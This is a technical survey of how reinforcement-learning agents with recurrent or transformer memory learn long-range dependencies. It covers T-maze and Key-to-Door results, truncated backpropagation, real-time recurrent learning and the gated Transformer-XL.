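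A positive return also doesn't rule out an exploration problem, since it shows that the agent reached the junction, which lies in the opposite direction from the cue. Ni and colleagues list 4,000 training episodes for the active maze, with the rate of random actions falling to $1/T$ over the first tenth of them. If those settings apply at $T = 250$, an agent that has come to prefer going right will randomly go left at the first step only about four times in the remaining 3,600 episodes. But the same calculation gives nine at $T = 100$, where the transformer did much better, so scarce exploration is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also list twice as many episodes, 8,000, for the passive maze.

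Discounting is another possible cause. The mazes are defined without a discount, but the agents trained with $\gamma = 0.99$. The table shows how much the trip to the cue is worth at $\gamma = 0.99$ and at $\gamma = 0.999$ to an agent that always uses the cue correctly ($p = 1$).

| Length of the active maze | Advantage with γ = 0.99 | Advantage with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.306 | 0.476 |
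| 100 | 0.185 | 0.453 |
| 250 | 0.041 | 0.390 |
| 500 | 0.003 | 0.303 |

At 250 steps, the network has to detect a difference of 0.04 between two values at the start of the maze. In the passive maze, the reward immediately follows the turn at the junction, so the correct turn is worth 1 more than the wrong one however long the maze is.

The argument by elimination is even weaker for the image tasks. There is no evidence that the transformer could remember the colour in Passive Visual Match, so its failure in Key-to-Door could come from poor memory as well as poor credit assignment. A longer apple phase may also add noise as well as delay. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares versions of Key-to-Door in which the apple rewards vary a little or a lot. When they vary a lot, even an agent that is good at collecting apples has a widely varying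 return, which weakens the signal for picking up the key.

*Decision Transformer* (2021) independently supports blaming the learning rule. It tests several methods on Key-to-Door with a fixed set of episodes generated by random actions, so no method has to explore. A transformer that learned to predict actions from the return that followed them could solve the task, and so could a method that imitated only the most successful episodes. CQL, a temporal-difference method, did poorly on the same data. This is decent evidence that temporal-difference updates are a bottleneck, provided the CQL agent could tell whether it had the key. Ni and colleagues think these episodes were probably around 90 steps long, so the difficulty may start well before 250 steps.

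The experiments show that replacing an LSTM with a small GPT-2 didn't get these agents past about 250 steps when they learned from temporal-difference updates. That is a narrower claim than "transformers do not improve long-term credit assignment". Going from one layer to four barely tests scale, and Ni and colleagues list the single architecture, its small size and the restriction to online model-free learning as limitations. A cleaner test would be to train an agent until it mastered the passive maze and then move it to the active one, because it would already have learned to use the cue.

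### Longer corridors and other memories

Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) soon broke the record of 1,500 steps in the passive maze. In *AMAGO*, they trained a transformer agent that solved the maze at lengths up to 10,000, where the GPU ran out of memory. The maze was designed to test only memory, but at such lengths it also tests exploration, because a single wrong move in the corridor wastes the episode. They therefore had the agent take few random actions in the middle of the corridor, and they changed the penalty so that it stayed informative after the first mistake.

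*Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent that holds a small number of past observations and chooses which one to discard at each step. With room for two observations, the agent trained in a passive maze of length 16 and then solved a maze of length one million every time. This worked with an LSTM, a transformer and a plain network with no memory of its own. Agents that kept the latest 16 observations failed in the long maze with all three networks.

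The million steps aren't directly comparable with the 1,500, because the agent never had to learn over a million steps. It learned in a short maze to keep the cue in memory, and the same rule works at any length. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found that learning what to keep got harder as the training mazes got longer.

A transformer can fail even in a very short corridor if the cue falls outside its context window. *Decision Titan* (2026) includes a T-maze with a dependency of six steps, tested with a context window of five. A standard decision transformer failed, while a version with an added memory that keeps learning during the episode succeeded.

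LSTMs have also struggled with long corridors in later work. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) reran the passive maze using code based on that of Ni and colleagues and added a linear recurrent unit, a network with a linear state update. Only the transformer solved the hardest maze. *Memo* (2025) compares two ways of using summaries of earlier segments in a 2,000-step corridor. An agent that passed its summaries forward recurrently was much less stable in training than one that could attend to stored summaries, and it never held a perfect score for three checkpoints in a row.

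This problem can appear even without reward. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), a recurrent network learns the T-maze by imitating an expert, so it doesn't have to work out which actions were good. Learning to carry the cue still tended to be harder with a longer corridor and a larger cue, although the results for a one-bit cue didn't worsen steadily.

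However, LSTMs don't always remember worse than transformers. *ALER* (2026) reports tests in the Endless T-Maze, where each new corridor brings a new cue. The corridors were only two to five steps long, and the agents learned with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The LSTM succeeded in every test episode with one, three or five corridors. A gated transformer succeeded in 47% of episodes with one corridor, 15% with three and 4% with five.

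The 47% is especially striking because a maze with one corridor doesn't require the agent to replace an old cue. A transformer can solve a 1,500-step task in one experiment and struggle with a five-step task in another, so the training algorithm and the details of the architecture matter. Shchendrigin and colleagues also found that the LSTM partly succeeded in 10-step corridors after training on shorter ones, while the transformer succeeded only at lengths within its training range. These corridors are much too short to test the limit of about 250 steps reported for the LSTM in 2023.

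### The image tasks turned out to be solvable

Later work showed that the poor results in Passive Visual Match and Key-to-Door are not general limits. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, ran both tasks with 250 and 500 steps in the apple phase. They used SAC-Discrete again and changed only the memory component between agents. Their own design stores a grid of numbers. At each step, it multiplies every number by a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on the current observation, then adds new content. The factors should average about 1 over time, which makes old information and its gradient less likely to vanish or explode.

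This agent solved Passive Visual Match perfectly at both 250 and 500 steps, while the next best memory fell from 77% to 25%. In Key-to-Door, the new agent had a high success rate, while the others, including GPT-2 and a GRU, learned nothing meaningful. The averages cover only three runs, but the gap is large. The linear recurrent unit in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* also beat the transformer in Passive Visual Match, which is further evidence that the transformer's near-chance result was due more to that particular agent than to the task.

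The Key-to-Door result is harder to reconcile with the 2023 conclusion, because changing the agent's memory overcame what looked like a credit-assignment problem, with no change to the learning algorithm. Good memory probably helped by making values easier to learn. If the agent's memory always shows whether it has the key, the network can learn that having the key is valuable anywhere in the apple room. Picking up the key then immediately raises the estimated value. If the memory loses this information, situations with and without the key look the same to the network, and temporal-difference updates cannot give them different values.

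The same agent might not solve the Active T-Maze. An agent with the key is rewarded as soon as it reaches the door, but a cue helps only if the agent has learned which way to turn in response.

### The robot tasks and the active maze

Further results confirm the transformer's weakness in the PyBullet tasks, with some exceptions. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* reports average scores of 88 for the linear recurrent unit, 75 for the LSTM and 39 for the transformer. According to the text, both recurrent networks beat the transformer in all eight tasks, but in the paper's table the LSTM did so in only five. When the policies could see both positions and velocities, the three averages were close (140, 140 and 135), so the gap seems to come from the missing information.

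The same work also compared the networks without reinforcement learning, by training them to predict a robot's state from its past observations. The transformer was again the least accurate, which suggests that slow learning from rewards isn't its only problem. Attention is well suited to retrieving one old cue, but working out a robot's motion requires combining observations into a current estimate, which a recurrent network does at every step.

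Of the limits reported in 2023, the one on the active maze has held up best. Grigsby and colleagues found no significant improvement on that maze with the transformer that had solved the passive maze at 10,000 steps. Their agent normally uses a discount factor of at least 0.999, which makes the discounted value of the trip to the cue at 250 steps almost ten times what it was in 2023, so heavy discounting probably isn't the main obstacle. Grigsby and colleagues agree with Ni and colleagues that the choice of sequence model doesn't change how temporal-difference updates assign credit. This is true of the update rule, but the Key-to-Door result suggests that the choice can still affect how well the rule works.

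Nangue Tasse and colleagues got good results in an active maze using Q-learning with a lookup table. Their maze continues after each goal and gives rewards only at the goals, so it doesn't penalize an agent for delays after reading the cue. Their result shows that an agent can learn to fetch a cue while also learning to remember it, but it doesn't show that a neural network can do so in the 250-step maze where both 2023 agents failed.

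## How does truncated backpropagation limit what a recurrent policy learns to remember?

The LSTM that Ni and colleagues tested in the passive maze started to fail at 250 steps, even though it received the whole episode. The gradient could travel from a wrong turn all the way back to the cue, but over that distance it can become too weak for the network to learn from. Most recurrent policies are further limited because their training saves computation by cutting off the gradient after a fixed number of steps, called the truncation length.

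### How the gradient fades

A recurrent policy updates its hidden state by $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t, \theta)$, where $x_t$ is the new observation and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Suppose we want to know how the loss $\mathcal{L}_T$ at step $T$ depends on the hidden state at a much earlier step $k$. A small change in $h_k$ changes $h_{k+1}$, which changes $h_{k+2}$, and so on up to $h_T$. By the chain rule, these effects multiply:

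$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_T}{\partial h_k} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_T}{\partial h_T}\; B_T\, B_{T-1} \cdots B_{k+1}, \qquad B_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}.$$

Each $B_i$ is a Jacobian, a table that gives the effect of every number in one hidden state on every number in the next. The network uses the same weights at every step, so their gradient is a sum with one term per step. Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, give the standard form, which for a loss at step $T$ amounts to

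$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_T}{d\theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_T}{\partial h_T}\,\bigl(B_T \cdots B_{k+1}\bigr)\, J_k,$$

where $J_k$ is the direct effect of the weights on $h_k$. In the passive maze, the term for $k = 1$ is the one that could teach the network to store the cue, and it has the longest product of Jacobians. The table shows how much of the signal is left if each Jacobian multiplies it by a constant factor.

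| Factor per step | After 50 steps | After 250 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.000000000004 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 1.01 | 1.6 | 12 | 145 |

A gradient signal that shrinks by 1% per step falls to less than a hundredth of its original size over 500 steps. Raising the learning rate doesn't solve this, because it also enlarges the terms for recent steps, which have hardly faded.

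The LSTM's cell equation, $c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$, slows the decay. On the direct path from cell to cell, the Jacobian is just the forget gate $f_t$, so the product is $f_T f_{T-1} \cdots f_{k+1}$. (The gates also depend on the previous hidden state, which adds less direct paths.)

An LSTM's forget gate has to stay very near 1, at about 0.9986, to keep half of the signal over 500 steps. With no bias, an untrained gate sits around 0.5, and nothing useful gets through even 50 steps. Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, followed a common practice and set the forget-gate bias to 2, which starts the gates at about 0.88. That still leaves only about 0.2% of the signal after 50 steps, so the LSTM must learn to carry signals further.

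The product of the forget-gate values across time steps determines both how much of the cell's old content survives and how much gradient flows back through the cell. A gate that erases the cue therefore also blocks the gradient that could have trained it to keep the cue.

Another remedy is to build the factor of 1 into the network. In *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026) multiply the hidden state by a unitary matrix, which changes its direction but not its length. This part of the update neither shrinks nor amplifies the gradient, however many steps it crosses. They trained agents with these networks using PPO and tested them on tasks including a 75-step T-maze. The largest gains, two to three times the baselines' reward, came in tasks such as RockSample, where a rover has to tell good rocks from bad ones with a noisy sensor.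 However, a unitary matrix cannot discard information, a weakness that Jing and colleagues had already addressed in 2017 by adding gates to a unitary network.

### Cutting an episode into segments

Full backpropagation through time must store every input and hidden state of the episode and work back through all of them for each update, which truncated backpropagation avoids.

In a passive maze of 500 steps, a truncation length $L$ of 50 divides the episode into ten segments. The training program runs the network over steps 1 to 50, backpropagates the losses from those steps as far as step 1, and updates the weights. It then passes the values of the hidden state at step 50 to the next segment, without the record of how they were computed, and repeats the process. If the agent takes a wrong turn at step 500, the gradient from that error stops at step 451, so it doesn't reach the earlier steps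 that determined whether the hidden state still contained the cue by then.

Tallec and Ollivier write this as a change to one line of the algorithm. If $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the total loss with respect to the hidden state at step $t$, and $\ell_t$ is the loss at that step, full backpropagation computes

$$\delta_t = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t} + \delta_{t+1} B_{t+1}.$$

Truncated backpropagation drops the second term whenever $t$ is a multiple of $L$. The gradient across the cut is then exactly zero, even if the network's gates would have preserved it.

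The hidden state can still pass between segments when truncation stops the gradient, and recent robot policies rely on this. In the training method in *TTT in VLA Models* (2026), later segments can use memory written during earlier ones, but no gradient flows back through that memory. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar scheme in one of its experiments, with a hidden state that resets only at the end of an episode.

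Value estimates can carry information about reward backward across segments. The temporal-difference target at step 50 includes the estimated value of step 51, so information about a reward at step 500 can propagate back through all ten segments over many updates. But the target is treated as a constant when gradients are computed. It provides a return for the earlier segment to predict, while no gradient from the later segment trains the earlier one to store the information needed later.

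In the passive maze, this makes the value estimates useless for learning to store the cue. An agent that turns correctly can expect the same return whether the cue was north or south, so the target at the cut is the same too. Value estimates can help in Key-to-Door, because having the key is worth more than not having it. If the later value estimates already reflect the key, the target does too, which gives the policy an incentive to keep track of the key in the earlier segment. This works only if some information about the key already reaches the later segment.

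A policy can sometimes use information from before the truncation point without having learned to preserve it. The hidden state may happen to retain a cue, and the policy can then learn to read it in the last segment. A policy that learns to hold a cue for 30 steps may also hold it for 500, because the same weights apply at every step. If the cue is lost in either case, training cannot correct the failure.

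The truncation length $L$ is also an upper limit on how many steps back the gradient can reach. Standard implementations cut a batch into non-overlapping segments, and Elelimy, White and colleagues (2024) point out in *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* that only the last step of each segment then gets a gradient over the full length. With $L = 50$, a cue and a decision 40 steps apart share a segment in only 10 of the 50 positions the cue can occupy. Overlapping segments would fix this, but the computation per update would grow with $L$.

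### When a cut is cheap and when it misleads

Truncation does little harm if the network forgets quickly. Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property*, prove that if the products of Jacobians decay exponentially, the error that truncation introduces into a step's gradient also decays exponentially with the step's distance from both ends of the segment. Near the start, the hidden state is wrong because earlier inputs are missing, and near the end, the gradient omits the step's effect on later losses. They suggest running the network over a longer stretch than the one whose gradients are used in the update.

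Because of this condition, the guarantee is weak for networks that could carry a cue through a long corridor. Suppose that every step had the same direct effect and that each Jacobian multiplied the signal by $\rho$. Over a long history, truncation to $L$ steps would then discard a share $\rho^L$ of the gradient. With $L = 50$, that is only 0.5% for a network that forgets quickly ($\rho = 0.9$), but 95% for one with $\rho = 0.999$.

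The truncated gradient can point in the wrong direction. Tallec and Ollivier built an example in which raising a parameter has a positive effect at first and a larger negative effect later, with delays of up to 23 steps. Truncated backpropagation diverged with truncation lengths of 10 and 100 and converged only with 200. Their example isn't a reinforcement-learning task, but it shows that a truncation length well beyond the longest delay isn't always enough.

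### What stored states and burn-in repair

Many agents store past experience in a replay buffer and train on segments drawn from it at random, so the hidden state from just before a segment may be missing. The simplest solution is to start each segment with an empty hidden state, but this prevents the network from using anything from before the segment during training, even if its hidden state held that information while the agent was acting.

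One repair is to save the hidden state along with the segment. The saved state goes stale, though, because the weights have changed since the agent recorded it and the current network may encode the same information differently. Burn-in produces a fresher starting state by running the current network over the steps just before the segment, without training on them. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied these problems in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and developed R2D2, an agent that combines both repairs.

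In the 500-step maze, a 50-step burn-in that starts from an empty state at step 401 can't recover the cue from step 1. A stored state can contain the cue, but only if the network encoded it while acting. Both methods improve the forward pass, but Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* that these methods raise returns without fixing the truncated gradient, since the gradient from the steps where the cue matters still doesn't reach step 1, where the network must learn to store it.

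R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games. This is good evidence that the starting recurrent state matters, but most Atari games require little memory, so the result provides little evidence about how much truncating the gradient harms learning.

### Training on whole episodes

The direct solution is not to cut. Whole episodes are expensive for an LSTM or a GRU because the network has to finish one step before it can begin the next. Morad and colleagues use recurrent networks whose updates are associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't affect the result:

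$$(a \bullet b) \bullet c = a \bullet (b \bullet c).$$

A GPU can then combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4, merge the two results, and so on. With enough processors, the time grows with the logarithm of the episode's length. The method joins complete episodes end to end on one long "tape". A marker at the start of each episode resets the memory so that nothing carries over from the previous one.

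One experiment examined how training on segments affects value estimates. It used a version of POPGym's Repeat Previous task that required ten steps of memory, with the segment length also set to ten. After training, the experiment measured how much each earlier observation affected the action value at the end of an episode. For one model, Fast and Forgetful Memory, about 90% of the value came from observations before the last ten steps, which a truncated gradient couldn't reach.

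This is a failure to ignore old observations, which differs from a failure to remember them. Morad and colleagues blame truncation, and it is true that a ten-step gradient can't teach a network to disregard what happened 50 steps ago. But the models they trained on whole episodes also depended on observations far older than ten steps, so truncation can't be the only cause. (Later tests in POPGym Arcade found value estimates that depend on irrelevant history too.)

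The learning curves are more persuasive. Across nine POPGym tasks and four recurrent models, with ten runs of each combination, models trained on whole episodes learned faster in nearly every case than models trained on segments, even segments of 100 steps. Longer segments always did better than shorter ones. Training on segments worked reasonably well in a pole-balancing task that requires two steps of memory, but less well in Count Recall, where the dependencies span the episode. Morad and colleagues chose the training settings using segments and reused them for whole episodes, which if anything favoured segments. Training on one task took about 887 seconds with either method.

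The comparison changes more than the gradient. Each segment starts from an empty hidden state, so the network also loses older information in the forward pass. Short episodes leave some segments partly filled with zeros, which wastes part of each batch. Morad and colleagues suspect that the gradient matters more than the wasted space, since longer segments waste more and still did better. But longer segments also lose less of the history, so the experiment shows that cutting up episodes hurts performance, but not how much of the harm comes from the missing gradient.

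### How far a frozen network can remember

Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested whether a recurrent network needs to learn what to retain. They froze the recurrent unit at its random initial weights and trained the rest of the agent. If learning what to retain were essential, the frozen network should remember poorly. Among other tasks, they used bsuite's one-bit memory task, with only blank observations between the bit and the answer, and doubled the delay from one test to the next.

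| Recurrent unit | Longest delay with 100% success |
|---|---|
| Linear recurrent unit, trained | 512 |
| Linear recurrent unit, frozen | 256 |
| GRU, trained | 128 |
| GRU, frozen | 128 |

Training the unit doubled the linear network's memory but made no visible difference to the GRU, although the trained and untrained GRUs may differ between 128 and 256 steps. The choice of architecture mattered at least as much as the training. Truncation probably didn't cause the GRU's limit, because the agents trained on stretches of 1,024 steps, long enough to contain the delays at which it failed. This fits the LSTM's failure in the passive maze, where backpropagation was not truncated.

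This is about the easiest kind of memory task with a long delay. Nothing arrives after the cue to overwrite it, so even a faint trace can remain readable. Wang and colleagues froze the unit's weights but let gradients pass through it, so the layer in front could still learn how to present the cue, and the agents weren't limited to learning how to read it. The result therefore shows that a network can retain one bit for hundreds of steps without learning how to retain it, but not that the agent can do without a gradient through time.

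On 18 POPGym tasks, the frozen linear unit slightly beat the trained one on average (0.464 against 0.458), while the frozen GRU kept 89% of the trained GRU's score. Some differences were larger, such as on the hardest version of a pole-balancing task with hidden velocities, where the trained GRU scored 1.00 and the frozen one 0.70. Training used stretches of only 128 steps, whereas an episode of the hardest Repeat First version can last 831 steps. The trained networks may have gained little partly because truncation kept them from learning to remember for longer. Wang and colleagues also left out Autoencode and Count Recall, which test memory for more than a single item, because of software bugs. They cite earlier work by others in which agents with frozen networks failed at counting tasks.

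The design of the fixed dynamics can matter a lot. A deep echo state network, a recurrent network designed to work with fixed random weights, averaged 0.22 on the hardest version of Repeat First, where the trained GRU averaged −0.49. On the easiest version of Repeat Previous, the same kind of network got only 0.09, while the trained and frozen GRUs both got perfect scores.

Elsayed and colleagues turned this into a design principle. Their agent learns from each observation as it arrives and then throws the raw data away, so the gradient goes back only one step. Under that constraint, a network that learns what to write gets feedback only at the moment of writing, when it can't know what it will need later. Their memory instead stores every input in a fixed way and learns how to look things up:

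$$H_t = \Lambda(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{read-out} = q_t^{\top} H_t.$$

Here $v_t$ is the stored content, $k_t$ is its address, and $q_t$ is the query. Fixed random projections of the latest two inputs determine the content. The address also includes a clock signal, so the agent can look something up by what it was or when it happened. The query acts on the current memory, so one step of backpropagation gives its exact gradient. The factor $\Lambda$, which sets how fast old entries fade, still has to be learned from short-range feedback. The agent almost always succeeded in a T-maze with delayed reward that required it to recall associations. However, the fixed-size memory stores everything, including useless information, and entries with similar addresses interfere with each other.

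### Cutting the gradient and nothing else

Isolating the effect of the missing gradient requires keeping the forward pass unchanged. Li, Huang and Duan (2026) did this in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, using a simulated four-rotor drone that had to follow a moving target. At each step, the policy computed two identical copies of its internal representation, one for the current step to use and one for later steps to read. Blocking gradients in the second copy changed how the policy learned without changing what it could read.

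Their simulator is differentiable, so gradients can pass through the physics as well as through the network. This gives an error two routes back through memory. Representation credit adjusts how the network summarises what it observes. Closed-loop credit passes through the stored observation to the earlier actions that moved the drone to where it made that observation. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single number $s_j$ for the drone's state, a stored value $n_j = w s_j$, and a later action $a_t = u n_j$. The weight $w$ affects the stored value directly and also affects the earlier actions that led to $s_j$, so

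$$\frac{d a_t}{d w} = \underbrace{u\,s_j}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{u\,w\,\frac{d s_j}{d w}}_{\text{closed-loop}}.$$

The table shows how much the final tracking error increased when they removed each route, averaged over 16 runs.

| What they removed | Increase with exact velocity | Increase with velocity hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Representation credit | within 0.3% | 26% |
| Closed-loop credit | within 0.3% | 15% |
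| All credit through memory | within 0.3% | 34% |
| Memory itself | none | 107% |

When the policy observed its exact velocity, it didn't need memory, and cutting the gradient didn't hurt performance. When velocity was hidden, the policy had to infer it from past positions. About two thirds of the benefit of memory remained even when no gradient reached the stored representations. The policy lost the other third because it didn't learn how to prepare information for later use.

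The two routes differ much as the passive and active T-mazes do. In the passive maze, the cue is visible and the policy only has to learn a representation that stores it. In the active maze, the policy must also learn to go and get the cue, which means changing an action because of what that action later puts into memory. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't differentiate through the environment, so backpropagation assigns credit only to the representation, and credit for the action has to come from the reward signal.

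The benefit of representation credit was also more robust than that of closed-loop credit. When Li and colleagues weakened the gradient by 20% at each step through the physics, removing closed-loop credit no longer raised the error, while removing representation credit still did. In 14 of 16 new runs, weakening the gradient reduced the effect of removing closed-loop credit more than the effect of removing representation credit. With noisy velocity, doubling the training time reduced the error added by removing closed-loop credit from 15% to 6%. The error added by removing representation credit rose from 14% to 22%, although this rise could be due to chance. In a fixed-wing aircraft with hidden velocity, removing both kinds of credit raised the error by a median of only 6%.

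The size of a route's gradient didn't predict how much its removal would hurt, so Li and colleagues recommend short comparison runs before choosing where to cut.

The policies were small transformers, and episodes lasted 32 steps. Transformer-XL also cuts the gradient at stored representations, in its case cached segments, so the test is realistic for that design. But with noisy velocity, a gradient through the latest eight stored steps was enough to remove any measurable penalty. The 34% is therefore the penalty for having no gradient through memory in a task that needs only a short one. In the passive maze, where the last decision depends entirely on one old observation, the penalty could be much larger, or zero if the network happens to retain the cue anyway.

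### Getting a gradient past the cut

Tallec and Ollivier cut backpropagation at random steps and scale up the gradients that remain. If the probability of a cut at some step is $c$, the algorithm multiplies any gradient that passes back through that step by $1/(1-c)$. A distant event then contributes rarely but with more weight, so the estimate equals the full gradient on average. In the example with delayed harms, this method converged in all five runs with segments averaging only 16 steps.

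Cutting backpropagation at random points and scaling up the gradient to compensate makes the gradient noisy. Suppose the cue appears at step 1, the decision comes at step 500, and the average segment is 50 steps long. If a cut is equally likely at every step, the gradient reaches the cue from the decision about once in 24,000 attempts, and is then multiplied by 24,000. Tallec and Ollivier make a cut less likely the longer the current segment has lasted. With the settings they used for a language model, this raises the chance to about one in 220. The language model improved only slightly, from 1.43 to 1.40 bits per character, where lower is better.

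Real-time recurrent learning avoids the backward pass through time altogether. The agent carries a table $S_t = dh_t/d\theta$, which records how every weight has affected the current hidden state through the whole episode so far. It updates the table at each step:

$$S_t = J_t + B_t\,S_{t-1}.$$

When an error occurs, the agent multiplies it by the table to get the gradient immediately, without storing past observations. The gradient is exact as long as the weights don't change during the episode, but frequent weight updates make the older entries stale.

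In an ordinary recurrent network with 128 hidden units, each of the 16,384 recurrent weights can affect all 128 units, so the table has about 2.1 million entries. Updating it takes about 268 million multiplications per step, and this number grows with the fourth power of the number of units.

Elelimy and colleagues made this computationally practical with recurrent trace units. Each unit is a pair of numbers that the network rotates by a learned angle and shrinks by a learned factor. The units don't feed into each other's recurrence, so each recurrent weight affects only its own pair, and the computation grows linearly with the number of units. In tests with simulated robots that hid either positions or velocities, agents with trace units outperformed those with GRUs and ordinary linear recurrent units of the same size. Longer truncation lengths let the other agents outperform them in only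 one task.

The better gradient explains only part of this success. In a prediction task, trace units beat a GRU even when the GRU's truncation length exceeded the longest delay. They also did better than linear recurrent units trained with the same real-time method. When Elelimy and colleagues recomputed the stale gradients during PPO training, performance got worse, possibly because stale gradients keep the policy from changing too quickly.

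The gradient still fades without truncation. In the update for $S_t$, old effects pass through the same Jacobians as in backpropagation, so a factor of 0.99 per step still leaves only 0.7% of the original effect after 500 steps. Random truncation gives the same faded gradient on average. Both methods therefore need a network that can keep these per-step factors close to 1.

Stacked layers add another difficulty because an upper layer's state depends on the weights and past states of the layers below, and tracking all of that makes the table large again. In practice, each layer treats the output of the one below as a fixed input, which makes the gradient approximate. *A Scalable Hybrid Training Approach for Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes a compromise that uses ordinary backpropagation within each segment and carries sensitivities forward from one segment to the next. *Adaptive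 Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) applies the real-time approach to driving and adds a separate mechanism for delayed rewards, since a gradient that reaches an old memory still doesn't identify which old action led to the reward.

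## How far back can a transformer policy see?

A recurrent policy has to carry a cue through every step until the cue matters, and the training signal has to come back the same way. Attention skips the steps in between. The output of an attention layer at step $t$ is a weighted average of the values $v_k$ from all the steps in its window:

$$y_t = \sum_k \alpha_{t,k}\,v_k, \qquad \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial v_k} = \alpha_{t,k}\,I.$$

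Here $\alpha_{t,k}$ is the weight that step $t$ gives to step $k$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The gradient passes between the two steps through a single factor, however far apart they are.

An untrained attention layer spreads its attention roughly evenly, so each of 500 steps gets only about 0.2% of the signal. An LSTM whose forget gates start at 0.88 passes back only about $10^{-28}$ over that distance, but one that has learned to hold its gates at 0.99 passes back 0.7%, more than the untrained attention layer. The transformer's main advantage is that it can strengthen the signal from a distant step by raising one attention weight, while the LSTM has to keep a gate open for 500 steps in a row. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang et al., 2019) suggests that attention's direct connections between distant steps make long dependencies easier to learn, and cites an earlier finding that LSTM language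 models used only about 200 words of context on average.

All of this holds only inside the window, and a long window takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, calculate that a small three-layer transformer with its full history in memory needs another 6 KB for every step, or about 5 GB after a day at ten steps per second. It also has to process more history at each decision. In practice, designers therefore limit the window and look for other ways to keep information from earlier steps.

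### The gated Transformer-XL

The simplest way to limit the window is to cut the history into segments and process each one separately, but then nothing before a segment can affect its output. Transformer-XL, which Dai and colleagues built for language, keeps the hidden states of earlier steps in a cache, which each layer reads along with the states of the current segment. Training treats the cache as a constant, so no gradient flows into it.

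Early reinforcement-learning agents that used transformers often performed no better than a random policy. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Parisotto, Song and colleagues got Transformer-XL to work with two changes to its layers.

A standard transformer layer has two submodules, attention and a small feed-forward network. The layer adds each submodule's output to that submodule's input and then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the result. The normalisation therefore alters the observation several times on its way through the network. Parisotto and colleagues moved the normalisation to the input of each submodule, which leaves a path from the bottom of the network to the top without rescaling. They hypothesise that the submodules output values near zero at the start of training, so the agent begins with a policy that reacts only to the current observation.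 In many tasks, the agent must learn to move around before it can benefit from remembering where it has been.

The other change replaces the sum with a gate:

$$g(x, y) = (1 - z) \odot x + z \odot \hat h.$$

Here $x$ is the submodule's input, $\hat h$ is a new candidate computed from $x$ and the submodule's output $y$, and $z$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. This is the GRU update rule, applied from layer to layer instead of from time step to time step. A bias of 2 starts $z$ at about 0.12, so roughly 88% of the input initially passes through each gate unchanged.

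Parisotto and colleagues compared these networks on DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional game levels. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a human scores 100.

| Network | Parameters | Mean score after 10 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 3 layers | 9.25 million | 99.3 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers, unchanged | 28.6 million | 5.0 |
| With moved normalisation | 28.6 million | 107.0 |
| With moved normalisation and gates, half width | 22.4 million | 111.5 |
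| With moved normalisation and gates, full width | 66.4 million | 117.6 |

The gated transformer's lead over the LSTM was largest on the levels that depend on memory. It also clearly outperformed an LSTM trained for twice as long on a task where a simulated robot has to discover the right order to press a set of pads and then repeat it. In a maze where the agent has to keep finding its way back to an apple, only the gated transformer reached human performance within 2 billion steps.

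These results made transformers a serious option for agents with memory, but they are weak evidence about memory length. The LSTM had less than half as many parameters as even the narrower gated transformer, and none of the tasks varied memory length alone. Adding pads, for instance, makes the search longer and also gives the agent more to remember. A gated transformer later did far worse than an LSTM in the much shorter corridors of the Endless T-Maze.

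### How far information can travel

The network of Parisotto and colleagues has 12 layers, and each can read 512 cached steps. At step $t$, the top layer reads states that the layer below computed up to 512 steps earlier. Those states already contain whatever that layer had read from up to 512 steps before them, and so on down to the observations. Information can therefore travel about

$$N \times M = 12 \times 512 = 6{,}144 \text{ steps}$$

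with $N$ layers and $M$ cached steps. (Reads within the current segment add a little more.) *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), a survey, gives the same formula and puts the attention cost of a segment with $T$ steps at the order of $T^2 + TM$. Stacking layers is thus a cheap way to extend the reach, since letting every layer read 6,144 steps directly would make $M$ twelve times as large.

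However, 6,144 steps is only an upper limit. A single read can't reach a cue that is 1,000 steps old, so a step in between has to copy the cue into its hidden state for a later step to read. The error at the junction can't train that copying, because the gradient stops at the cache. Parisotto and colleagues trained on stretches of 95 steps, so the gradient covered less than 2% of the distance information could travel.

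The stopped gradient does less harm within the first 512 steps. The weights that turn cached states into keys and values still get a gradient, so the policy can learn to look up a cue in the cache if the cached state happens to contain it. Beyond 512 steps, the policy has to rely on copying that it learned over shorter distances. This could work, because the weights are the same at every step, but training doesn't correct the copying when it fails.

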